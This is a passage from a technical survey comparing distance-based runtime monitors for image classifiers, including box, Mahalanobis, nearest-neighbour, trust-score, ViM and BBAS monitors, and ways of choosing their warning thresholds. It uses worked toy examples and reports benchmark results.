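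Descriptions of the monitor differ on which centre it uses. In an early preprint from September 2020, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger measure distance from the centre of the box and state that every point on the boundary has a distance of 1, which is true only if the centre is the midpoint. The 2023 version instead refers to cluster centres, which the monitor can move when it receives new data. But its discussion of retraining describes the boxes as covering the training values, and boxes centred on the mean may not cover them if the radius is half the width.

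The README in VeriXAI's *into-the-unknown-extended*, the code repository for the 2023 paper, has no information about which centre the code uses, so confirming this would require reading the source files. Any reimplementation of the monitor needs an explicit choice of centre, because a threshold of 1 means something different in each case.

### One extreme coordinate

The formula keeps only the largest result, so a single component determines the score. A vector that is 1.2 radii from the centre along one component and exactly at the centre along the other 39 gets a score of 1.2. A vector that is 1.2 radii away along all 40 gets the same score, even though it seems much stranger.

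The same problem exists inside the box. A vector at a corner of a 40-dimensional box is one radius from the midpoint along every component, so its distance is 1. Its Euclidean distance, with each component measured in radii, is √40, or about 6.3. There may be no training vectors near that corner, but the monitor still accepts the vector at the default threshold.

Taking the maximum works better than averaging when a novel input differs strongly in only one component, because an average over 40 components would dilute the difference. However, every extra component adds another chance for a harmless deviation to cause a false warning. PCA lowers this risk by reducing the number of components, but it may also discard a direction in which the novel input would have stood out.

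The radii are sensitive to individual vectors too, because they depend only on the lowest and highest values in the cluster. The additional training vector at (0.9, 0.48) increases A's radius for neuron 1 from 0.11 to 0.30 and reduces the distance of (0.54, 0.48) from the midpoint from 1.18 to 0.2. A single unusual training image can thus make a prediction that would have triggered a warning appear very reliable. Clustering can prevent this if it puts the outlier in its own cluster, but that creates a different problem.

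### Radii of zero

A cluster with a single vector has a radius of zero along every component, so the formula would divide by zero. The same can happen for one component of a larger cluster. Three of B's training vectors, (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), have neuron 1 switched off. If they formed a cluster, its radius for neuron 1 would be zero. A new vector whose value for neuron 1 is 0.001 would be infinitely far away, and a value of 0 would give 0/0, which is undefined.

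ReLU makes this quite likely when a monitor uses neuron values directly, because it sets every negative value to zero. PCA removes neurons that are constant across all the vectors it analyses, but a component can still be constant within one cluster. The box monitor avoids this problem because an interval from 0 to 0 contains only 0, so the verdict is always defined.

The published formula has no rule for this case, so an implementation has to add one. It could set a minimum radius, but the scores would then depend on an arbitrary number. With a minimum of 0.001, a value of 0.01 for neuron 1 gives a distance of 10, while a minimum of 0.01 gives a distance of 1. Leaving out the constant component avoids this choice but may lose useful information, since a neuron that was never on for a class in training but is on now could be a good sign that the input is novel. Requiring a minimum number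 of vectors per cluster solves the problem for clusters with a single vector, but not for neurons that are off throughout a larger cluster.

Very small radii cause a milder version of the same problem. The vector (0.54, 0.48) is 26 from B because B's radius for neuron 1 is only 0.02. Scores this large mostly reflect how little the training vectors varied, so the difference between a score of 26 and one of 44 is not very informative.

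### What the calculation costs

For each cluster, the monitor performs one subtraction, one division and one comparison per component, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of components and the number of clusters. The monitor stores two numbers per component and cluster, as many as the box monitor. Kueffner and colleagues used layers of 40 neurons for the digits and clothing, 84 for the traffic signs and 256 for CIFAR-10, so the distance itself takes little computation.

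PCA requires an additional weighted sum of all the neurons for each component. This is little work compared with running the network, but kernel PCA takes more computation because it compares each new vector with stored training vectors. Kueffner and colleagues found that rebuilding the monitor after the network had learned new classes took an average of 59 seconds for MNIST, 194 seconds for the traffic signs and 2,477 seconds for CIFAR-10, where kernel PCA accounted for most of the time. They report that the time averages out to the order of milliseconds per input, which they consider fast enough for real-time use.

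The early preprint compares complete runs in which the network and monitor also learned new classes. On MNIST, a run took 896 seconds with the distance score and 526 seconds with plain boxes. On Fashion-MNIST, it took 1,469 and 561 seconds. Lukina and colleagues say the distance monitor takes slightly more computation, which understates the gap on Fashion-MNIST, where the run took more than twice as long. However, the two monitors requested labels and triggered retraining at different times, so most of the difference may not come from computing distances.

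### Why the score is not a probability

Kueffner and colleagues give the distance, as a measure of confidence, to the person who checks the monitor's warnings. It is easy to misread. Unlike a probability, it has no upper limit. A score of 6 means that a vector is six radii from the centre along its most unusual component, not that the prediction is six times as likely to be wrong as one with a score of 1.

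The formula uses only the feature vectors of known classes, so it can't be used to work out how many wrong predictions have a score of, say, 1.2. That depends partly on how often novelties occur. In Kueffner and colleagues' experiments, the network was initially trained on only about half the classes, so a warning about a randomly chosen input would have been correct about half the time. If only one input in a hundred were novel, a score of 1.2 would be much weaker evidence of an error, even with the same network, monitor and feature vector.

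Turning the score into a probability would require labelled predictions from conditions like those in which the monitor will operate. One could then calculate what fraction of predictions with scores near 1.2 were wrong, preferably for each class separately because the score's units differ between classes. Without this step, the score can still rank predictions, and the AUROC measures only that ranking.

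## What other distances in hidden layers are used?

The quantitative monitor stores each cluster's centre and its range along each component. Other monitors store different information about the same training vectors, such as how the neurons vary together or where each vector lies. Even with the same network and training data, two monitors can rank a pair of inputs in opposite order by how unusual they are.

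### Three distances, three rankings

Suppose a feature layer has two neurons and one class has eight training vectors. Four are near the origin, at (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and four are further out, at (6, 7), (7, 6), (7, 8) and (8, 7). The two neurons' activations rise and fall together, so all eight vectors lie close to a diagonal. Of three new vectors, (1, 4) is off the diagonal, (9, 9) is on it but beyond the outer group, and (4, 4) is on it in the gap between the two groups.

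A single box around the training vectors runs from 0 to 8 for both neurons, so its centre is (4, 4) and its radius is 4. The box distance of (1, 4) is 3/4 = 0.75.

The Mahalanobis distance compares a vector's deviation from the mean with how much the training vectors vary in that direction. In this example, the mean is also (4, 4), and the square of the distance is

D² = (x + y − 8)² / 37 + (x − y)² / 1.

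The first term measures deviation along the diagonal and the second measures deviation across it. The divisors 37 and 1 are the averages of (x + y − 8)² and (x − y)² over the eight training vectors. For (1, 4), D² is 9/37 + 9 ≈ 9.24, so D is about 3.04.

The nearest-neighbour distance is the Euclidean distance to the closest training vector. For (1, 4), that vector is (1, 2), at a distance of 2.

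| New vector | Box | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), off the diagonal | 0.75 | 3.04 | 2 |
| (9, 9), beyond the end | 1.25 | 1.64 | 2.24 |
| (4, 4), in the gap | 0 | 0 | 3.61 |

Each distance is largest for a different vector. The box does not account for the correlation between the neurons, so it accepts (1, 4). The Mahalanobis distance models the data as one cloud that is densest at its mean, so the empty gap counts as perfectly typical. The nearest-neighbour distance is large in the gap, but it weights all directions equally and gives (9, 9) a higher score than (1, 4).

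Preprocessing can change these rankings. With one box per group, the box distances become 3, 2 and 3, so the vector in the gap is no longer typical. With PCA and a single box, they become 3, 1.43 and 0, the same order that the Mahalanobis distance gives.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made the Mahalanobis distance a standard choice for neural networks. For a feature vector h, their score, with the sign reversed so that higher means less reliable, is

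M(h) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the mean of class c's training vectors. The covariance matrix Σ records how each pair of neurons varies together around the class means. All classes share one Σ, so the formula treats them as Gaussian clouds with the same shape and orientation. The formula gives the squared distance, and squaring doesn't change the ranking.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by its link to softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They conclude that the features of a softmax network might be Gaussian too. The argument is only suggestive, because features with other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities.

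They also found that choosing the class with the smallest distance was as accurate as the network's own predictions. This shows that the classes are well separated, but not that they are Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the feature vectors of each class for normality, and the vectors failed.

The score uses the distance to the nearest class rather than to the predicted class. This should matter little in late layers, where the two are usually the same.

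Much of the improvement reported in 2018 came from two additions to the plain distance. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The plain distance then detected 54.5% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the softmax score. Slightly altering each image's pixels to reduce its distance before scoring raised detection to 92.3%, probably because the change reduces the distance more for familiar images. Combining several layers without altering the pixels gave 91.5%, and doing both gave 96.4%. Altering the pixels slows the monitor because it has to calculate how each pixel affects the distance and then run the network again.

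### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Researchers divide out-of-distribution images into "far" ones, which look very different from the training data, and "near" ones, which resemble it but belong to other classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers are far, while CIFAR-100 images are near because they show similar kinds of object.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why the distance often fails on near images. They split it into a sum over independent directions,

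MD = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d,

where l_d is the vector's deviation along direction d and λ_d is the variance of the training data in that direction. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images stood out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the other directions they deviated about as much as familiar images did, and those directions contributed so much to the sum that they obscured the difference.

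Their remedy is to subtract the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together:

RMD_k = MD_k − MD₀.

The Gaussian for class k and the overall Gaussian are almost the same along a direction in which the classes do not differ, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%, and from 83% to 100% in a simulation where unfamiliar inputs differed from familiar ones in only one direction.

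Subtracting MD₀ never changes which class is nearest, because MD₀ is the same for every class. The drawback is that if an input is extreme only in a direction that the classes share, its relative distance can stay small even though its plain distance is large.

The relative distance also helped when training went on for a long time. On a genomics benchmark, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66% to 53% as the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, while the relative distance improved. But for a large image network pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative distance was slightly worse, with an AUROC of 93.1% compared with 94.4% for the plain distance. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

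*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance performs poorly on near out-of-distribution images. It addresses this by adjusting the covariance matrix, which also improved the relative distance.

### Removing the length of the feature vector

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace another weakness to the length of feature vectors. Nearly all vectors in a Gaussian cloud with many dimensions have about the same length, but in several image networks the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes.

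The Mahalanobis distance tended to increase with the vector's length, whether or not the image was familiar. A monitor could therefore accept an unfamiliar image just because it activated the network weakly and produced a short vector. This can happen with a completely black picture, which should be easy to reject.

Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distance. This version has no settings to tune, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out. On one network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, normalising reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%. Three networks were also given 17 tests with simple artificial images, and a distance failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of them.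 The plain distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on the three networks, while the normalised distance failed none.

Normalisation made the results worse for 3 of the 44 ImageNet networks tested. Two of the three were trained with a method that already produced vectors of regular length. Normalising also discards information. In the two-neuron example, (4, 4) and (9, 9) become the same vector, so no distance can separate them.

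### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the overall shape of a class. Sun and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length, sort the training vectors by their Euclidean distance from the new one, and use the k-th smallest distance as the score:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Here z is the new normalised vector and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest training vector. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar input look typical. A larger k requires several training vectors to be nearby. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100 from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000.

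They found that the nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the raw features of an ordinary classifier and that normalisation was essential. On CIFAR-10, with 95% of familiar images accepted, their monitor accepted 29.2% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 37.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five test collections, but its average was worse because it accepted 68% and 84% of the images in the other two.

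The network's training mattered more than the choice of distance. Sun and colleagues trained another network with a method that draws feature vectors of the same class together. The monitor then accepted fewer unfamiliar images, 11.1% with nearest neighbours and 16.5% with a Mahalanobis distance. Someone who has to monitor a finished network cannot get this gain.

Sun and colleagues' score ignores class, so a vector surrounded by training images of cats gets a low score even if the network labels it a dog. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) describes an earlier method that uses the predicted class. It finds the k nearest training vectors and produces a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the density of neighbours carrying the predicted label. The paper also describes two changes to the network's training, one to separate the classes by distance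 and the other to include images altered to fool the network. Combining the two changes gave worse results.

### The trust score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) compares the predicted class with its closest rival. The trust score is

T = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

A high value supports the prediction, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to a distance score. Before measuring distances, the method removes a chosen fraction α of each class's training vectors from the sparsest areas, so that a few mislabelled or odd images don't make a class seem close. It can measure distance to the nearest remaining vector, the k-th nearest or a class centre, in any layer or in the raw pixels.

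The toy classes A and B from earlier show what the ratio measures. Suppose the network predicts A for all these vectors and α is zero.

| Feature vector | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.54, 0.48) | 0.02 | 0.53 | 27 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| (0.04, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| (90, 10) | 89.98 | 90.48 | 1.01 |

The vector (0.04, 0.30) is one of B's training vectors, so its score of 0 is a clear sign that the label is wrong. A nearest-class distance could not give that sign. The last row shows a weakness of the trust score, which is that the ratio approaches 1 as a vector moves away from both classes, and a familiar image halfway between them also scores 1. The trust score measures how well the predicted class fits compared with the alternatives, so a novel input can score above 1 without resembling any class.

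### Intervals and subspaces

Hashemi and colleagues proposed a simpler monitor in 2021 that models each neuron's values with a Gaussian. It stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each neuron and class, and checks whether the neuron's value is within μ ± kσ. Unlike the box monitor's limits, these limits do not depend entirely on the two most extreme training images, but they ignore correlations between neurons. In the two-neuron example with k = 2, the limits are −2.2 and 10.2 for both neurons, and all three new vectors fall within them.

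Even a familiar input will often have some neurons outside their intervals. If a neuron's values are Gaussian, 4.6% lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. With 40 independent neurons and intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean, about 84% of familiar inputs would have at least one neuron out of range. A monitor with such narrow intervals therefore has to accept inputs that have a few neurons out of range.

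*ViM* (2022) looks for unusual combinations of neuron values. It uses PCA to find the main subspace, the few directions that account for most of the variation in the training vectors. The residual r is the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside this subspace. In the two-neuron example, the main subspace is the diagonal. The residual is 2.12 for (1, 4) and zero for (9, 9) and (4, 4), so the residual alone would detect only (1, 4).

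*ViM* therefore combines the residual with the network's class scores o₁, o₂ and so on. It multiplies r by a constant α, fixed in advance from the training data, and treats the product as the score of an additional class:

ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σᵢ exp(oᵢ)).

The additional class also restores information that softmax loses about the overall level of the class scores. When the residual is zero, the additional class has a score of 0. Its probability is then 0.7% if the known classes score 5, 0 and 0, but 99.3% if they score −5, −10 and −10, so weak evidence for every known class is now a warning sign. The final score combines the scores of all known classes with a residual that does not depend on any class.

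### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

Yahiaoui and colleagues published Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS) in March 2026. BBAS keeps the original monitor's boxes but applies them to more layers, groups the training images differently and outputs a graded score.

Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers. Each channel in such a layer applies one small filter at every position in the image, which produces a grid of values. Recording a range for every position would take a great many numbers, and the monitor might give a warning just because an object had moved sideways. BBAS instead records three numbers per channel:

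- the share of positions with a positive value
- the lowest value
- the highest value.

It adds the feature vector from the last hidden layer. It also scales this vector and each layer's lists of lowest and highest values to length 1.

The original monitor clustered the same vectors that its boxes enclosed, which works badly when the vectors are very long. BBAS clusters the training images by a shorter description. In a fully connected ReLU network, the description is the on/off pattern of the neurons, compared by Hamming distance, which reuses the idea behind Cheng and colleagues' monitor. In a convolutional network, it is the share of positions with positive values in each channel, compared by the sum of absolute differences.

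The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, rounded down, so a CIFAR-100 class with 500 images has 22 clusters. The monitor then draws a box around the recorded values of each cluster.

Yahiaoui and colleagues group images by on/off pattern for a geometric reason. As long as no neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off, every neuron's value is a linear function of the pixels, and the inputs a box accepts form a single convex shape with flat sides. If the box allows n neurons to be either on or off, the accepted inputs may fall into as many as 2ⁿ such pieces. Clusters with similar on/off patterns keep n small, so their boxes should contain less empty space. The analysis assumes fully connected networks without scaling. The tested networks had convolutional layers or were transformers, and scaling vectors to length 1 gives the pieces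 curved edges, so the analysis only motivates the design.

BBAS offers two scores. The exceedance count is the number of recorded values outside a box. The exceedance distance adds up how far outside they are:

count = min over boxes of Σᵢ 1[vᵢ is outside its range]

distance = min over boxes of Σᵢ (how far vᵢ is outside its range).

Both take the minimum over the boxes of the predicted class. The toy class A shows how they differ from the quantitative monitor's score (here without scaling the vectors).

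| Feature vector | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.48) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0.54, 0.48) | 1 | 0.02 | 1.18 |
| (0.04, 0.30) | 2 | 0.41 | 6 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | 2 | 0.73 | 12.67 |

BBAS sums over all neurons instead of keeping only the largest deviation, so a vector slightly out of range on 40 neurons scores much higher than one slightly out of range on a single neuron. BBAS also never divides by a radius, so neurons that were constant in training don't cause undefined or infinite scores. However, it gives every vector inside a box a score of zero, and the count doesn't measure how far out of range a value is. The exceedance distance does, but in raw units, so neurons with large values can dominate it.

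The predicted class may be a poor reference when the network is unsure. BBAS therefore has a weighted version, which computes the score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities. For (0.54, 0.48), the count is 1 for class A and 2 for class B. If the softmax probabilities are 60% for A and 40% for B, the weighted count is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Weighting made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

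### Storage and running cost

The following figures are for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and a feature layer of 512 neurons. They leave out the convolutional values that BBAS also records.

| Distance | Numbers stored | Class used |
|---|---|---|
| Interval per neuron | 10,000 | predicted |
| Mahalanobis | 267,000 | nearest |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 530,000 | nearest |
| Main subspace | up to 262,000 | none for the residual |
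| Boxes, 70 per class | 717,000 | predicted, or all if weighted |
| Nearest neighbours | 25.6 million | none |
| Trust score | up to 25.6 million | predicted and nearest other |

Yahiaoui and colleagues present boxes as a compromise between the compact Mahalanobis distance and storing every vector. With this many clusters, the boxes take up more space than even the relative Mahalanobis distance, but only a small fraction of what nearest neighbours need.

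Computation follows a similar pattern. Checking one interval per neuron takes 512 range comparisons, and checking the 70 boxes of the predicted class takes about 36,000. Weighted BBAS checks all 700 boxes. A Mahalanobis or subspace distance needs roughly one multiplication per stored number. An exact nearest-neighbour search goes through all 25.6 million stored numbers, although Sun and colleagues note that approximate methods can search billions of images in milliseconds. BBAS took 0.8 seconds to score the whole CIFAR-100 test set, compared with 4 seconds to run the network on it.

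### What the choice of layer changes

Yahiaoui and colleagues started with boxes for the last hidden layer alone, then gradually added boxes for convolutional layers before it. The table shows the AUROC in percent for using the exceedance count to detect far and near images.

| Layers with boxes | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
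| With 1 convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| With 2 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| With 4 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

On CIFAR-100, each additional layer in the table made far images easier to detect and near ones harder, except that three layers were about as good as four on far images. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which differ between photographs and handwritten digits but hardly at all between two collections of similar photographs. Values that carry no useful information still add to the count and make the score noisier.

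Combining layers worked well for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance in 2018, but it did badly in Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the combined version had an AUROC of 99.2% for handwritten digits but 52.5% for photographs of places, which is close to guessing. Its average over four far collections was 73.9%, compared with 89.7% for the single-layer version. Lee and colleagues chose the weight of each layer using validation examples, so the combination may work only when the unfamiliar images resemble those examples.

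Early layers are therefore useful for a monitor that must detect a broken camera or a change in lighting, but the last hidden layer is the safer choice for detecting new objects in ordinary scenes, at least when there are many classes.

### Recent comparisons

The most useful comparisons apply several distances to the same trained networks. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

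| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| *ViM* | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% |

The normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks, but results differed more between networks than between methods. The plain distance accepted between 20% and 96% of unfamiliar images across networks, and the normalised distance accepted between 18% and 53%. A distance that worked on one network may therefore need retesting on another.

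Yahiaoui and colleagues compared BBAS with other scores using OpenOOD, a public benchmark with fixed networks and test collections. The next table gives the AUROC in percent, where higher is better.

| Score | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.8 | 80.3 | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 | 58.7 | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.9 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
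| Nearest neighbours | 82.4 | 80.2 | 90.2 | 71.1 |
| *ViM* | 81.7 | 75.0 | 92.7 | 72.1 |
| BBAS count, predicted class | 88.0 | 77.5 | 91.8 | 75.5 |
| BBAS count, weighted | 88.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 78.6 |

BBAS clearly outperformed the other distances on far images, but much of its lead came from using more layers. With boxes for only the last hidden layer, its results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were within about one percentage point of those for nearest neighbours. The box score itself may therefore be no better than the nearest-neighbour distance, though boxes make it possible to add layers with little extra computation.

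The results on near images were less decisive. Yahiaoui and colleagues rank weighted BBAS first among the distances, but on CIFAR-100 its best version was only 0.1 points ahead of nearest neighbours and level with softmax. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the relative Mahalanobis distance let through fewer near images than any version of BBAS on three of the four datasets. On ImageNet, SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal values instead of measuring a distance, beat BBAS on both far and near images.

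Yahiaoui and colleagues applied BBAS to the output of the last block in two transformer networks. On near images, its weighted count did best, with AUROCs of 82.3% and 83.0%, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best competing scores. On far images, *ViM* did slightly better than BBAS for both networks.

All these tests measure the detection of unfamiliar images, not of ordinary mistakes. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not include the normalised Mahalanobis distance, so the tests do not show how it compares with BBAS. Their results also cannot be compared directly with Müller and Hein's. Both studies tested a ResNet-18, a common small image network, on CIFAR-100 with the same six collections of unfamiliar images, but the softmax score accepted 81% of unfamiliar images in Müller and Hein's study and 57% in Yahiaoui and colleagues' study. Softmax has no settings to adjust, so the difference probably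 comes from how the networks were trained.

Both studies included nearest neighbours, so comparing each distance with that method is a little more informative. Weighted BBAS accepted about 48% of unfamiliar images, compared with 56% for nearest neighbours. The normalised Mahalanobis distance reduced the share from 77% to 73% on Müller and Hein's ResNet-18, and from 51% to 44% on average over eight networks. These gains are too similar, and the networks too different, to say which distance is better.

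## How is the threshold chosen?

A distance score only ranks predictions, so the monitor needs a threshold to accept or reject them. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong predictions but also causes more false warnings. Some rules for choosing it need only the training data, and others need examples of errors or people who label inputs while the system is running.

### A fixed value of 1

The simplest choice is a threshold of 1 for every class, the default that Kueffner and colleagues use. It needs no extra data and matches the original box monitor when distances are measured from the midpoint.

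However, a threshold of 1 does not correspond to any particular rate of false warnings. Up to 1.3% of new digits but up to 19% of new traffic signs could fall outside their box, according to the earlier rough calculation for single boxes. Kueffner and colleagues found on MNIST that the threshold's starting value affected precision, even though their monitor adjusts the threshold later. For a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, 1 has no special meaning, so the threshold has to come from data.

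### Accepting 95% of correct predictions

Researchers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. Those who want to detect unusual inputs set it to accept 95% of familiar inputs instead, whether or not the network gets them right. In both cases, they sort the scores for that group and choose the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. The scores should come from a calibration set, because training images tend to lie closer to the stored centres than new images do.

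Suppose a monitor has scored 1,000 labelled predictions, 100 of them wrong. The counts below are invented, and the row for 1.5 matches the earlier example of a monitor's mistakes.

| Threshold | Errors caught (of 100) | False warnings (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| 1.2 | 92 | 108 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 65 | 9 | 88% |
| 3.0 | 30 | 0 | 100% |

The 95% rule sets the threshold at 1.5, where 45 of the 900 correct predictions trigger a warning. The rule is based only on correct predictions, so the threshold would still be 1.5 if the monitor caught only 8 errors there instead of 80. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it doesn't control how many errors the monitor misses.

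*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that thresholds chosen this way accept between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar inputs on the OpenOOD benchmark. For CIFAR-10 alone, *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32% to 91%. Both papers treat "familiar" as the positive outcome, so their "false positives" are unfamiliar inputs that were accepted, rather than false warnings.

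### Minimising expected cost

A missed pedestrian does more harm than an unnecessary check by a human operator, and the choice of threshold can reflect this difference. According to Dang and colleagues, research on classifiers that may refuse to answer goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The principle is to refuse whenever the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from refusing.

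Suppose every warning costs w and every accepted error costs e. If a prediction has probability q of being wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of q × e. The monitor should therefore warn when

q > w / e.

If an error costs 20 times as much as a warning, the limit is 1/20, or 5%.

One cannot compare a distance score directly with this limit, because the score is not a probability. But with labelled examples, one can add up the losses at each threshold, counting a missed error as 20 warnings. In the table, a threshold of 1.2 produces 200 warnings and misses 8 errors, for a loss of 200 + 8 × 20 = 360. At 1.5, the loss is 125 + 20 × 20 = 525. Of the five thresholds, 1.2 has the lowest loss. If a missed error counted as only two warnings, 2.0 would have the lowest.

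This is the most principled of the rules because it is based on what matters to the user. But it requires deciding how bad each mistake would be, and the labelled errors must resemble future ones in kind and frequency. Dang and colleagues point out that most work in Chow's tradition assumes that data in use resemble the training data. Safety monitors are needed largely for cases where that assumption fails.

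### Searching for the best F1 or g-mean

Someone who cannot put a price on mistakes can choose the threshold that maximises a summary measure instead. Two common ones are

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

g-mean = √(recall × specificity),

where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. The search itself is simple. One sorts the scores of the labelled examples, calculates the measure with the threshold at each position in the list, and keeps the best.

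| Threshold | F1 | g-mean | Cost if an error costs 20 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 465 |
| 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 360 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 525 |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 774 |
| 3.0 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1,430 |

Choosing the threshold by F1 gives 2.0 and choosing it by g-mean gives 1.2, so the same monitor would miss 35 errors at the first threshold and 8 at the second. Each measure implicitly weights the monitor's mistakes in a way the user has not chosen.

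F1 also depends on how many of the predictions are wrong, because precision does. If 800 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, rejecting all of them would give an F1 of 0.89, slightly more than the 0.88 at a threshold of 1.5. The g-mean avoids this problem because a monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, and therefore a g-mean of zero.

### What knowing the threat in advance is worth

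Tuning the threshold on labelled errors requires choosing which errors to use, since nobody has examples of a problem that has not yet occurred. Dang and colleagues studied this choice with 24 monitors. They used two networks for each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN, and applied four monitoring methods to each network. The methods were the softmax score, the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor and the energy score, which combines all the class scores into one number. The networks' accuracy ranged from 73% on CIFAR-100 to 93% on CIFAR-10.

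Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time:

- three collections of images from classes the network did not know
- three changes to ordinary images, which made them brighter, coarser or blurred
- three kinds of deliberate attack, called FGSM, PGD and DeepFool.

For each threat, Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold on four sets of data: ordinary test images alone, ordinary images plus examples of that threat, ordinary images plus examples of the other eight threats, and all of these combined. They evaluated the resulting thresholds on the same separate mixture of ordinary images and examples of that threat, and they counted wrong predictions, rather than unusual inputs, as the errors to catch.

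The study first chose thresholds by maximising F1, but in 116 of the 864 cases (24 × 9 × 4) the resulting monitor rejected every input in the evaluation data. It therefore tried two remedies. The first repeated examples from the smaller group, wrong or correct, until the groups were closer in size, and then maximised F1. The second maximised g-mean instead. Running all 864 cases with each remedy gave 1,728 outcomes.

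The best tuning data were ordinary images plus examples of the threat being evaluated, which most closely resemble the evaluation data. When the tuning data already included the other eight threats, adding that threat made no significant difference, apparently because its examples were too small a part of the mixture.

A user who does not know the threat can tune the threshold with or without a collection of assorted threats. Dang and colleagues found that the collection helped when they chose the threshold by F1 and hurt when they chose it by g-mean. They then compared the better version of each strategy. Ordinary images with g-mean gave significantly better g-means than assorted threats with F1, and F1 did not differ significantly. They therefore recommend tuning on ordinary images alone, with g-mean, when the threat is unknown.

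These results are average ranks and significance tests, which show that knowing the threat helps but not by how much. Dang and colleagues do give figures for one case, a Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 facing FGSM, an attack that changes pixels slightly. They chose this case because the strategies differed strongly and the monitor separated errors reasonably well, with an AUROC of 84.8%.

| Tuning data | Chosen by | Errors caught | Correct predictions accepted | g-mean |
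|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | F1 | 97.1% | 54.9% | 0.730 |
| Ordinary images and the attack | F1 | 90.9% | 68.1% | 0.787 |
| Ordinary images and other threats | F1 | 93.7% | 64.9% | 0.780 |
| Ordinary images | g-mean | 90.9% | 68.1% | 0.787 |
| Ordinary images and the attack | g-mean | 87.9% | 71.3% | 0.791 |
| Ordinary images and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 84.3% | 0.719 |

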